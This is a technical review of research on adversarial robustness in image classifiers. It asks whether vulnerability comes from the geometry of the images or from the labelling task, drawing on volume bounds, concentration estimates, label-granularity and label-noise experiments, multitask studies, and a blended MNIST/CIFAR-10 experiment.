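The proof removes a layer of thickness ε from the region, because a picture that is safe from attack must lie at least ε inside the edge. Removing this layer from an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 leaves a ball of radius 1 − ε, with (1 − ε)ⁿ of the original volume. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, that is about four parts in a hundred trillion. The Brunn–Minkowski theorem, a standard result about volumes, extends this to regions of other shapes. For most of the class to be safe from attack, most of it must therefore lie in the tiny volume that remains.

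Pal and colleagues call a class packed into a small volume "concentrated", a term easily confused with concentration of measure. Concentration of measure makes adversarial perturbations hard to avoid when data spread out evenly, whereas a class packed into a small volume may not have this problem. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses the clearer term "localised" for such a class.

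Localisation is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues showed that localisation is sufficient if the classes are also separated. Suppose each class k has a set S_k that contains all but a share δ of the class's pictures, and at most a share γ of the class's pictures lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. In the simplest case, where the sets are fully separated, this classifier gives label k to everything within ε of S_k.

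They illustrate this with two classes on a high-dimensional sphere. The first lies within a cap of radius 0.1, with its images' distances from the cap's centre distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.1. The second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class's density is unbounded at the centre of the cap, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues no longer applies, and a flat cut along the cap's edge separates the classes robustly. An attacker who can move an image by at most 0.01 can get only about a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second misclassified. The result proves that a robust classifier exists but does not provide a general way to train one.

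The separation condition also depends on the labels, because regrouping the same images into different classes changes which ones have to be far apart. The labels affect the volume of a class too, though less directly, by determining which images belong to it.

### Do real photographs occupy a small enough volume?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated these volumes for three collections. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 images made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify which generator made each image.

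For each class they fitted a box around the images, turned to line up with the directions in which the images vary most. The estimate is

$$\lambda_c=-\frac{\ln \mathrm{Vol}(\mathrm{Box}_c)}{n}$$

so the box has volume e^(−λn) and its typical side has length e^(−λ). For VegSeed the average λ rose from 0.80 in pictures 32 pixels wide to 2.91 in pictures 96 pixels wide. The typical side therefore shrank from about 0.45 to 0.05, while the number of sides rose from 3,072 to 27,648. Over the same range, λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

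The method needs more images per class than each image has pixel values, and a VegSeed class has only 300 images. The researchers flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered the originals until they had at least 30,000 per class. Such copies resemble one another, so the boxes may well be smaller than the true classes. Because the method needs so many images, these estimates were also limited to pictures at most 96 pixels wide, while the attack experiments used pictures up to 400 pixels wide.

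Still, the estimates would have to be wrong by a huge factor to rescue the bound for the cube. If a class fits in a box of volume e^(−λn), its highest density is at least e^(λn). Write γ for the mean squared change per pixel value, so that ε² = nγ. The guaranteed probability of vulnerability can then be no higher than

$$1-\frac{e^{-n(\pi\gamma-\lambda_c)}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}$$

This is positive only if πγ is at least about λ. (The exponent contains π, as in the original proof. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues noticed that the published theorem had 2π by mistake.) For λ = 0.8, γ must be about 0.25, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.5 in every pixel value, enough to turn any picture a uniform grey. The attacks in their experiments typically needed a γ between 0.0001 and 0.000001, where the expression is far below zero, so the theorem is correct but gives no information about these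 pictures.

### Estimating the limit on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Another version of the inevitability argument starts from a classifier's own mistakes. If a classifier mislabels a share α of pictures, those pictures form an error region, and an attacker only has to move other pictures into it. The best possible classifier with that clean error has the error region that grows least when extended by ε:

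$$h(\mu,\alpha,\varepsilon)=\inf_{E}\{\mu(E_\varepsilon):\mu(E)\ge\alpha\}$$

μ(E) is the share of images in region E, and E_ε is E plus everything within ε of it. Any classifier with a clean error of α has a robust error of at least h.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated h by searching for slow-growing regions outside a set of boxes drawn around dense clusters of images. They matched the clean errors of Mądry and colleagues' networks as closely as they could. On MNIST, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, their best region gave a robust error of 8.28%, compared with 10.70% for the network. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, it gave 29.21%, compared with 52.96%. The robust error of digit networks seemed to be near its lower limit, while that of photograph networks seemed to be well above it.

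That apparent difference came largely from the search method. Every region found this way gives an upper bound on h, and a better region can lower that bound. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched for flat cuts through the space that put all the errors on one side. On artificial Gaussian data, where the exact theoretical answer is 84.13%, their method found 84.18%. On real images, it found regions that grow much more slowly than those found before.

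| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Clean error | Robust error, boxes | Robust error, flat cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | about 1.2% | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5% to 6% | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | 5% to 6% | 17.46% | 8.01% |

With flat cuts, the attack adds about half a percentage point to the error on MNIST and about one point on CIFAR-10. Concentration of measure can therefore explain very little of a robustness gap of more than 40 points. Prescott and colleagues concluded that it is not an important cause of current classifiers' vulnerability.

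Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, objected that these estimates ignore the labels. The formula for h depends only on the image distribution, so it gives the same limit for every task on the same photographs. It also allows the imaginary classifier's errors to fall anywhere. With two Gaussian clusters, the slowest-growing error region lies on the far side of one cluster, well away from the boundary between the classes, and even a simple classifier would be right there.

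To make the limit more realistic, Zhang and Evans required the errors to fall on ambiguous images. They used CIFAR-10H, which records how a group of people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. They scored each image as 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the largest share who chose any other label. The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. It averaged below 0.1 over all test images but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the errors of leading robust networks, so they required the error region to average at least 0.17.

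For classifiers with a clean error of at least 8%, this lowered the estimated ceiling on CIFAR-10 robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%. As with the earlier estimates, a better search could raise the ceiling again. The current record of 75.28% is not far below it, but the record network has a clean error of only 6.4%, which would allow a higher ceiling. A little information about the labels changed the estimate far more than the attack did in the results of Prescott and colleagues, so it is hard to treat the limit as a property of the images alone.

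### Does a larger picture make an attack easier?

CIFAR-10 images have almost four times as many values as MNIST images. To test whether this difference in dimension explains the gap, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. At b = 2, a digit has 3,136 values, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 photograph. Networks were still far more vulnerable on the photographs, with or without adversarial training, which rules out dimension as the main cause. The researchers attribute the gap to the photographs being more varied and less tightly packed, but their comparison can't confirm this because the task changed along with the images.

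A photograph taken at higher resolution contains finer detail, whereas enlarging an image of a digit adds no information. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore started with high-resolution pictures and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side. They trained four network designs with four kinds of training or defence, separately for each dataset and resolution, which made 192 networks in all. They attacked each network with a form of PGD that had no effective limit on the perturbation and stopped as soon as the label changed. Their main measure is the mean squared change per pixel value (MSE) needed to fool a network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

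This change fell as resolution rose. For the most robust network at each resolution, it fell almost 6-fold on Food-30 between 64 and 400 pixels, about 15-fold on VegSeed and over 20-fold on ResynthDB. The total ℓ2 change follows from the definition of the mean:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{n\times\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A colour picture has n = 3 × 64² = 12,288 values at 64 × 64 pixels and 3 × 400² = 480,000 at 400 × 400 pixels. For Food-30, this gives √(12,288 × 0.000316) ≈ 2.0 at the lower resolution and √(480,000 × 0.0000568) ≈ 5.2 at the higher.

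| Dataset | MSE, 64 pixels | MSE, 400 pixels | ℓ2 change, 64 pixels | ℓ2 change, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The larger images are easier to attack when the change to the image is measured by MSE, but harder to attack in all three datasets when it is measured by total ℓ2 change.

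When the same picture is resized, the change per pixel is a fairer measure than the ℓ2 change. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 looks the same at any resolution, but its ℓ2 size doubles when the picture's width and height double. Shafahi and colleagues proved a matching result for enlarged digits. If every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable to an ℓ2 change of ε with some probability, then every classifier of digits enlarged b times is vulnerable to a change of bε with at least that probability, and the reverse also holds. Going from 64 to 400 pixels multiplies the width by 6.25, so the ℓ2 change needed on Food-30 would have to rise from 2.0 to about 12 for the networks to be equally robust per pixel, but it rose only to 5.2.

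The training may account for part of this shortfall. Adversarial training used up to 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had a fixed ℓ2 length, as is usual for this attack, the training perturbations could reach a total ℓ2 length of only 2.0, which changes each pixel much less in a large picture than in a small one. The trend does not depend on adversarial training, however, because the MSE needed on Food-30 also fell about 8-fold for an undefended ResNet-50, a common network design.

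Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes mainly from the interplay of geometry and data or from the architecture of neural networks. A classifier for pictures 256 pixels wide could first average each 4 × 4 block, then pass the result to a network built for pictures 64 pixels wide. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker would need at least as large a change per pixel as on the small pictures. A classifier therefore doesn't have to be less robust per pixel at higher resolution, provided the smaller network's clean accuracy is acceptable. But the high-resolution networks generally had better clean accuracy, and the fine detail that makes this possible may also be easier to attack.

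There is more direct evidence that networks leave room for improvement. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared the photographs in each CIFAR-10 class with the much larger set of images that a network confidently assigns to it. To sample that set, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network gave the class a probability above 90%. They then estimated how many independent directions the images vary in, using the participation ratio

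$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j v_j\big)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}$$

where the v_j are the variances along the principal directions. If all the variation lies in one direction, d is 1, and if it is equal in all n directions, d is n.

The photographs in a class had about 10 dimensions by one measure and about 20 by another, while the images that a network with standard training assigned to the class had about 3,060 out of 3,072. On ImageNet, where each picture had 150,528 values, a natural class still had about 20 dimensions, but the set of images the network assigned to it had over 130,000. Using a simplified model, Salvatore and colleagues calculated that the expected squared distance from a random point to a region falls from about 500 when the region has few dimensions to about 50 when it has as many as the whole space.

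The count of 3,060 partly reflects the random starting images. If small adjustments are enough to make the network classify noise as a cat, the adjusted images keep most of the original noise's variety, which makes the count a poor measure of the region's volume. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy, although even the most robust had regions of far higher dimension than the photographs. This correlation doesn't establish that high dimension causes the vulnerability, since adversarial training could reduce both.

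## The view that the task decides: changing labels while keeping the pictures

Labels can affect robustness both by defining the decision that an attacker tries to change and by influencing what a network learns. A network trained to recognize ten kinds of object may rely on different features from one trained to sort the same pictures into two groups, even if both are then tested on the same two-group task.

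Most experiments testing this view change either the labels used in training or the decision under attack, and these two changes give quite different results. Kunhardt and colleagues changed both in an experiment covered in the next section, where they gave either digit labels or object labels to the same blended images, each half digit and half photograph.

### One set of pictures, two labelling rules

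The earlier example from Ding and colleagues is the clearest proof that the task can matter. In it, the label of a random picture depends on either its first value or the average of all 3,072 values. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can change 6% of labels under the first-value rule and at least 91% under the average rule.

That 91% is a loose lower bound. The sum of 3,072 independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 1,536, with a standard deviation of √(3,072/12) = 16. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 shifts the sum by about 96, or six standard deviations. Only a few pictures in a billion lie farther than that from the boundary.

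No training method can make a classifier more robust here without giving up clean accuracy, because a classifier with perfect clean accuracy has to put its boundary where the rule puts it. A classifier that always returns the same label, for instance, is right half the time with or without an attack.

The example proves that the task alone can determine how robust a perfect classifier is, although Ding and colleagues presented it as a change to the images. Their map moves every picture to a new place in the cube and carries its label along, but the map can be chosen so that the pictures are spread evenly both before and after the move. P(x) is then the same in both cases, and only P(y|x) differs.

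The size of the effect depends on the norm. Under the ℓ2 norm, each additional value the attacker changes uses some of the budget, and the two rules are about equally robust. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the attacker can change 20% of labels under the first-value rule and 27% under the average rule. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can change 100% and 92%, so the average rule is slightly more robust there.

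How robust a brightness rule can be also depends on the pictures. Real photographs vary much more in overall brightness than these random pictures do, so a rule that separated bright photographs from dark ones would leave far more of them at a safe distance from the boundary.

### A coarser question about the same photographs

For real photographs, the simplest way to change the task while keeping the images is to merge classes. CIFAR-100 has 100 fine classes in 20 coarse groups, so a network that mistakes a pine for an oak is wrong about the fine class but right about the group. Merging classes can never make a given network less robust, since any perturbation that changes the predicted group also changes the predicted fine class.

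Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much it helps. They trained networks on the 100 fine labels and counted the coarse answer as correct if the predicted fine class belonged to the right group. An ordinary PGD attack is designed only to make the fine answer wrong, and often leaves the prediction in the right group, so they added an attack that targets each fine class outside that group in turn, stopping if one attempt succeeds.

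The table gives their results for 200 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises the network for giving different outputs for a picture and its perturbed copy.

| Training | Fine, clean | Fine, ordinary attack | Coarse, clean | Coarse, ordinary attack | Coarse, attack aimed at other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.21% | 0.01% | 82.57% | 24.94% | 0.00% |
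| Adversarial | 58.62% | 20.94% | 69.81% | 37.02% | 24.00% |
| TRADES | 57.12% | 26.52% | 67.67% | 41.27% | 28.80% |

Cutting the number of classes from 100 to 20 did very little for robustness. The coarse question looks much easier to defend under the ordinary attack, but most of that advantage disappears when the attacker aims at the coarse answer. The adversarially trained network then keeps 24.00% accuracy on the coarse question, compared with 20.94% on the fine one. Its clean accuracy is also higher on the coarse question, so the share of clean accuracy it keeps is similar, at 34% on the coarse question and 36% on the fine one. The comparison is a little unfair to the coarse question, because the aimed attack makes up to 95 attempts per picture and the ordinary attack makes only one.

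Ma and colleagues also changed the training labels. They built a classifier from one network trained to identify the 20 groups and 20 smaller networks that each tell apart the classes within one group. With adversarial training, its coarse accuracy under the aimed attack was 24.40%. They call this a significant improvement over 24.00%, but they attacked 1,000 pictures, so the difference is four pictures.

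### Why two-class labels can make a network fragile

There is a theoretical reason to expect training labels to matter even when the decision under attack stays the same. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, who are not the Li and colleagues who retested the robust dataset, studied artificial pictures that fall into k clusters. Each picture has d values and is the centre of its cluster plus random noise:

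$$x=\mu_j+\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I_d),\qquad \|\mu_j\|_2=\sqrt d$$

The cluster centres are all at right angles to one another. Roughly half the clusters form the positive class, and the rest form the negative class. Any two centres are √(2d) apart, so a classifier can withstand ℓ2 changes of at most about half that distance.

The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron multiplies the picture by a list of weights, adds up the results and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Half of the neurons count towards the positive class and half towards the negative. Li and colleagues proved that when such a network is trained on two-class labels by gradient descent, every neuron on the positive side ends up with nearly the same weights, proportional to the sum of all the positive centres. The same happens on the negative side with the negative centres. They call this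 feature averaging, and their proof settled a conjecture Min and Vidal made earlier in 2024.

The proof tracks the weights through training, starting from very small values. After the first update, every training picture activates all the neurons on its own side, so those neurons all receive the same updates from then on. A picture that the network classifies less confidently has a steeper loss, so it changes the weights more, and the network's confidence in it catches up with the others. Every centre in a class therefore enters the weights at almost the same rate. The two-class loss does not reward a neuron for telling one positive cluster from another.

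An averaged network classifies unperturbed pictures almost perfectly, but it gives an attacker many small things to change at once. Take a picture at the centre of a positive cluster. Subtracting a little of any positive centre lowers the network's score, and so does adding a little of any negative centre. All k directions help the attacker equally. Moving 1/k of the way along each is enough to bring the score to zero, and because the directions are at right angles, the total length of the change is only

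$$\sqrt{k\cdot\frac{d}{k^2}}=\sqrt{\frac dk}$$

Li and colleagues then trained the network on the cluster labels instead, with a separate output for each cluster. To get a two-class answer, they converted the outputs to probabilities and subtracted the total for the negative clusters from the total for the positive ones. With these labels, gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre, and the two-class answer withstands changes of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Changing only the training labels, while keeping the same pictures and the same decision under attack, therefore improves the robust radius by a factor of order √k.

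In the cluster model, a robust boundary exists for the two-class decision, but gradient descent with two-class labels doesn't find it. Li and colleagues wrote down a two-class network that withstands changes of √d/3. In the two-rule example, by contrast, the correct boundary itself ran close to almost every picture.

Cluster labels don't guarantee robustness either. Li and colleagues built a counterexample in which the output for cluster j uses the weights

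$$\mu_j+\sum_{l\in J_s}\mu_l$$

where J_s is the set of clusters in the same class as j. For a picture from cluster j, this output is about 2d, the outputs for the other clusters in its class are about d, and those for the opposite class are near zero. The network names the cluster correctly and its training loss is almost zero, yet a change of order √(d/k) still reverses the two-class answer, because the class average is still inside every output. The good result therefore depends on what gradient descent does with the cluster labels, starting from small weights.

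The theorem also assumes extreme conditions, such as a number of pixel values that grows at least as fast as k¹⁰. In simulations with ten clusters, 3,072 values and 1,000 training examples, the averaging still appeared, and it persisted with 50,000 examples, but it required a small learning rate and small starting weights. Adversarial training with two-class labels also pushed the network towards separate features, though less cleanly than cluster labels did, and left it slightly less robust.

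### Ten labels or two on real pictures

Li and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST by grouping the digits into odd and even. On CIFAR-10 they merged the first five classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) into one label and the other five into a second. For each dataset they trained one ResNet18 on the two merged labels and another on the original ten, then used PGD to attack the two-class decision of both. The network trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy as the attack budget grew, on both datasets and under both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ norm. The paper reports these results only as curves, without printed values.

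In these experiments, Li and colleagues turned ten outputs into a two-class answer by adding the network's raw outputs, known as logits, for the five positive classes and subtracting those for the other five. The theorem adds probabilities instead. This choice makes a large difference in the cluster model. The table gives the smallest ℓ2 change that reverses the answer for a picture at the centre of its cluster, when each class has the same number of clusters.

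| Training labels and two-class answer | Directions that help the attacker | Smallest successful change | With ten clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | k | √(d/k) | 0.32√d |
| Clusters, raw outputs added | k/2 + 1 | √(2d/(k + 2)) | 0.41√d |
| Clusters, probabilities added | 2 | √(d/2) | 0.71√d |

When the raw outputs are added, small rises in every output of the opposite class all add to that class's total, so the attacker can again spread the change over many directions. Adding probabilities instead prevents this if the network is confident, because the largest output takes nearly all the probability and small rises in the others barely change it. The attacker then has to lower the output for the true cluster and raise one rival above it. With many clusters, adding raw outputs leaves an advantage of only about √2 over two-class training, however large k becomes. The experiments didn't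 test the theorem's rule for combining the outputs, and the real networks may have gained robustness for other reasons.

PGD was also the only attack used. Earlier tests of the robust dataset showed that relying on PGD alone can be badly misleading when a network is overconfident. That problem could apply here, because a sum of ten raw outputs may well be on a larger scale than the output of a two-class network. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, gives another reason for caution about the final step. He replaced the usual last layer of a CIFAR-10 network with one that picks the class whose average features are nearest to the image's features. After ordinary training, the modified network kept much more of its accuracy under small perturbations. The way a network turns features into an answer can therefore change its measured robustness even when the pictures and labels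 stay the same.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion as the one by Li and colleagues. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) trained one ResNet50 on the 100 fine labels of CIFAR-100 and another on the 20 coarse ones. They then converted the fine network's predictions to coarse labels by adding its raw outputs within each coarse class. The converted network made fewer errors under PGD than the one trained on coarse labels, at every perturbation budget they tried. In a two-dimensional example with separate blobs of points, training with a different label for each blob also put the boundary further from the points than training with two classes did, though not as far as adversarial training did.

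The benefit seems limited to small perturbations. The standard network of Ma and colleagues was also a ResNet50 trained on the 100 fine labels, and its coarse accuracy was zero under the aimed attack at both 4/255 and 8/255. Its coarse prediction was the group containing its top fine class, whereas the other network added raw outputs, so the two aren't exactly comparable. But fine labels don't replace adversarial training at the perturbation sizes most researchers use.

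Whether fine labels help may also depend on which classes are merged. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues, 2025) studied this for clean accuracy, using small networks. If the task is to tell animals from vehicles, a network that also learns to tell cats from dogs has learned a redundant boundary, one the task doesn't need. That boundary is needed if the task instead groups cats with trucks and dogs with cars. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, fine labels never improved accuracy on the grouping with high redundancy and consistently improved it on the grouping with low redundancy. With intermediate redundancy, they helped when training pictures were scarce and hurt when there were plenty.

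Pirovano and colleagues explain the crossover by two opposing effects. Fine labels carry extra information, which limits overfitting when there are few pictures. They also make the task harder, so a small network with many pictures to fit starts to make mistakes even on the training set. Networks with more parameters per training picture tended to gain more from fine labels.

The merged CIFAR-10 task of Li and colleagues has low redundancy in this sense, because it separates cats from dogs, deer from horses and automobiles from trucks. If robustness follows the same pattern as clean accuracy, this grouping favours fine labels, and they would help less with a more natural grouping such as animals and vehicles. The CIFAR-100 result of Sanyal and colleagues counts against this, because fine labels still helped there even though the coarse groups were natural.

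### Wrong labels

Label errors are also part of P(y|x), and both CIFAR-10 and MNIST contain some. A few random errors don't change the best label for each picture, so the optimal classifier stays the same. But they can make a network less robust to adversarial examples if it memorizes them. Sanyal and colleagues proved this for any classifier that fits every training label.

Their theorem is easiest to follow when the pictures fall into N small balls of radius ρ, each containing an equal share of the pictures and only one true class. Suppose that each training label is wrong with probability η. With probability at least 1 − δ, every picture is then vulnerable at a budget of 2ρ, provided that the number m of training pictures satisfies

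$$m\ge\frac N\eta\,\ln\frac N\delta$$

With this many pictures, each ball contains on average ln(N/δ) mislabelled ones, so the chance that some ball has none is at most δ. Any other picture in a ball is then within 2ρ of a mislabelled one, which the classifier gets wrong. With 100 balls and 1% of labels wrong, about 92,000 training pictures are enough to make every picture vulnerable with 99% probability. Clean accuracy can stay almost perfect, because the classifier might be wrong only on the mislabelled pictures.

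The theorem barely applies to the original datasets, because it requires mislabelled pictures very close to ordinary ones. In both datasets, even the nearest training images with different labels are more than twice the usual ℓ∞ perturbation budget apart. Sanyal and colleagues accept that networks are much more vulnerable in practice than memorised errors alone would make them.

Their experiments suggest that a network can also be wrong in a wide region around a memorised error. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the pixels, and flipped some of the labels. When the pixel noise was weak, the network couldn't separate the mislabelled examples from the others, failed to memorise them and stayed robust. When the noise was strong, it memorised them all. Its clean error then stayed close to zero over a range of proportions of flipped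 labels, while its error under attack rose steeply. The successful perturbations mostly moved pictures closer to mislabelled examples in the network's internal features. On the full MNIST dataset, random labels also increased the error under attack much faster than the clean error.

Adversarial training prevents some of this memorising. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. A standard network fitted every training label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 had been randomised. But 15% of the 60,000 training images is 9,000, and about 8,100 of those would have received a wrong label, so the adversarially trained network must still have learned most of the wrong labels.

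### Extra tasks

A network can also learn several tasks from the same pictures at once, such as marking which object each pixel belongs to (segmentation) and estimating how far away each point in the scene is (depth). In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argued that networks are vulnerable partly because they learn too few tasks.

Their theorem concerns an attacker who wants to raise the average loss over M tasks. For a small budget, the damage is proportional to the length of the gradient of that average. If the gradients of the separate tasks are random, have mean zero and are equally large on average, they partly cancel, and the vulnerability is proportional to

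$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)r}{M}}$$

where r is the correlation between the gradients of any two tasks. (The general theorem lets r differ from pair to pair.) With ten unrelated tasks, the vulnerability falls to 0.32 of its value for one task. With a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to 0.74, and no number of extra tasks can bring it below 0.71.

The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who targets only one of the tasks, because the attack then doesn't use the other tasks' gradients. That case is closer to the question of whether training labels matter, and Mao and colleagues tested it experimentally. Using Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks, they trained 110 networks, each on a main task and one auxiliary task, and attacked only the main one. In 90 of the 110 cases, the network did better under attack than one trained on the main task alone. The average improvement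 across all 110 pairs was 10%. On street scenes, an auxiliary task raised a segmentation score under 100 steps of PGD from 10.15 to 11.22 out of 100. The score on unperturbed pictures was about 49, so the auxiliary task prevented very little of the damage.

*Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2021) reports a larger replication that trained 935 networks on combinations of the same 11 Taskonomy tasks. The benefit held under one norm but was unreliable under another and at larger attack budgets. With two larger network designs, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attacker targeted one task. The paper attributes the disagreement to the choice of tasks. It proves a bound on the effect of adding a task that depends on how vulnerable the new task and the weakest existing task are, not on the number of tasks.

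Giving the tasks unequal weights in the training loss seemed to restore the benefit when the networks were attacked with PGD. For a network that learned depth together with segmentation, PGD increased the depth error by 5.74 times its clean value with equal weights and by 1.25 times with unequal weights. Auto-PGD, a stronger attack that is part of AutoAttack, increased the error by 17.17 times with equal weights and 18.27 times with unequal weights, so the unequal weights had mostly made PGD fail rather than making the network more robust.

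Some of the benefit from well-chosen tasks remained under the stronger attack. The increase under Auto-PGD was 23.88 times for a network trained on depth alone, so adding segmentation did help. Adding surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face, gave 24.10 times, about the same as depth alone.

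## The view that both matter: digit and object recognition on blended images

The experiments so far changed either the images or the labels, and usually the networks and attacks also differed between studies. Kunhardt and colleagues compared both factors in one design, with the same networks, training and attack throughout. They trained some networks to classify the digit in a blended image and others to classify the object. They published the study in February 2021 as a memo of the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT.

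### A score for a whole range of budgets

Most of the studies above report robust accuracy at one or two perturbation budgets. Kunhardt and colleagues wanted a single number for a whole range of budgets, and one that would be fair to networks with different clean accuracies. Let f(ε) be a network's accuracy under an attack of strength ε. At each strength, the relative change in accuracy is

$$C(\varepsilon)=\frac{f(\varepsilon)-f(0)}{f(0)}$$

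A value of −0.6 means that the network has lost 60% of its clean accuracy. Averaging this over all strengths from 0 to ε₁ gives

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_1}\int_0^{\varepsilon_1}C(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{f(0)\,\varepsilon_1}\int_0^{\varepsilon_1}f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon-1$$

The average is never positive as long as attacks don't improve accuracy. Adding 1 gives a score that is easier to read:

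$$R=\frac{1}{f(0)\,\varepsilon_1}\int_0^{\varepsilon_1}f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

R is therefore the average accuracy over the range, divided by the clean accuracy. It equals 1 if the attack has no effect at any strength and is close to 0 if even weak attacks make the network misclassify almost every image.

Dividing by clean accuracy matters because the study's ResNet50 networks reached about 99% clean accuracy on MNIST but only about 80% on CIFAR-10. Suppose each network's accuracy fell linearly to half its clean value as ε rose from 0 to 0.3. The MNIST network would average about 74% and the CIFAR-10 network about 60%, which makes the MNIST network look more robust. Measured by points lost, the CIFAR-10 network would look more robust, since it would lose 40 points and the MNIST network 49.5. R would be 0.75 for both networks.

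### Three network designs and four combinations

Kunhardt and colleagues used three network designs. LeNet, built in the 1980s for handwritten digits, is a small convolutional network, a type that scans an image with small filters. ResNet50 is a much larger convolutional network. The third design has a single hidden layer of 7,500 units, each connected to every pixel value, so it has no built-in preference for local patterns. Its first layer alone has about 23 million weights, which makes it similar in size to ResNet50.

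They trained each design on four combinations of images and task: digits on MNIST, objects on CIFAR-10, and either digits or objects on the blended images. A blended image F is the pixel-by-pixel average of an MNIST image M and a CIFAR-10 image C:

$$F=0.5M+0.5C$$

To blend the digits with the object images, the researchers enlarged the MNIST digits to 32 × 32 pixels and gave them three colour channels, so every picture in the study has 3,072 values. They shuffled both datasets before each epoch (one pass through the training images), which paired digits and objects at random. The digit therefore gives no information about the object, and the same blend rarely appears twice in a network's training. The researchers tested all the networks on the same blended images.

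Each design was trained 20 times on each of the four combinations, using the same 20 sets of initial weights for every combination so that a lucky set would not favour one of them. Training was standard, without data augmentation, and lasted 300 epochs for LeNet and the fully connected network and 125 for ResNet50. Learning rates and other settings stayed fixed within each design.

The attack was FGSM, a single-step method, at nine strengths: 0, 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. R is the area under the straight lines joining the nine accuracies. The attack was repeated at six stages of training, and average scores were compared using Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume equal variances, at a significance level of 0.05.

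### Digits stay more robust when the images are the same

The table gives the average R at the end of training, with the standard deviation over the 20 runs in brackets.

| Images and task | LeNet | ResNet50 | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 0.521 (0.011) | 0.572 (0.040) | 0.313 (0.001) |
| Blended, digits | 0.239 (0.004) | 0.296 (0.018) | 0.150 (0.001) |
| Blended, objects | 0.087 (0.004) | 0.084 (0.007) | 0.023 (under 0.001) |
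| CIFAR-10, objects | 0.097 (0.008) | 0.139 (0.038) | 0.034 (under 0.001) |

The evidence that the task affects robustness comes from the blended images. Both rows use the same images, network design and attack, and differ only in the task. Networks that name the digit score between 2.7 and 6.5 times as high as networks that name the object. The digit networks also scored higher at every later stage of training that Kunhardt and colleagues tested and, for the fully connected design, after the first epoch too.

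The evidence that image statistics matter comes from comparisons that hold the task fixed. Digit classifiers score about half as high on blended images as on MNIST, in all three designs. Their clean accuracy is about the same on both, so this result doesn't depend on the division in R. Object classifiers also score lower on blended images than on CIFAR-10, though by much less. Blending also halves the contrast of both the digit and the photograph, so the same ε is a larger change relative to each.

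For ResNet50, the score drops by 0.276 from MNIST to blended digits, then by 0.212 when the task changes from digits to objects. It rises by 0.054 from blended objects to CIFAR-10. The image and task effects look similar in size, but they can't be treated as shares of the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the design tests only one sequence of steps between the two datasets and other differences are confounded with both factors.

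Kunhardt and colleagues conclude that images and task affect robustness both independently and jointly. Their results support the independent effects better than the joint one. Blending lowers the robustness of the digit networks far more than that of the object networks, which might mean that the effect of the images depends on the task, but the object networks' robustness was already so low on CIFAR-10 that it could not fall much further.

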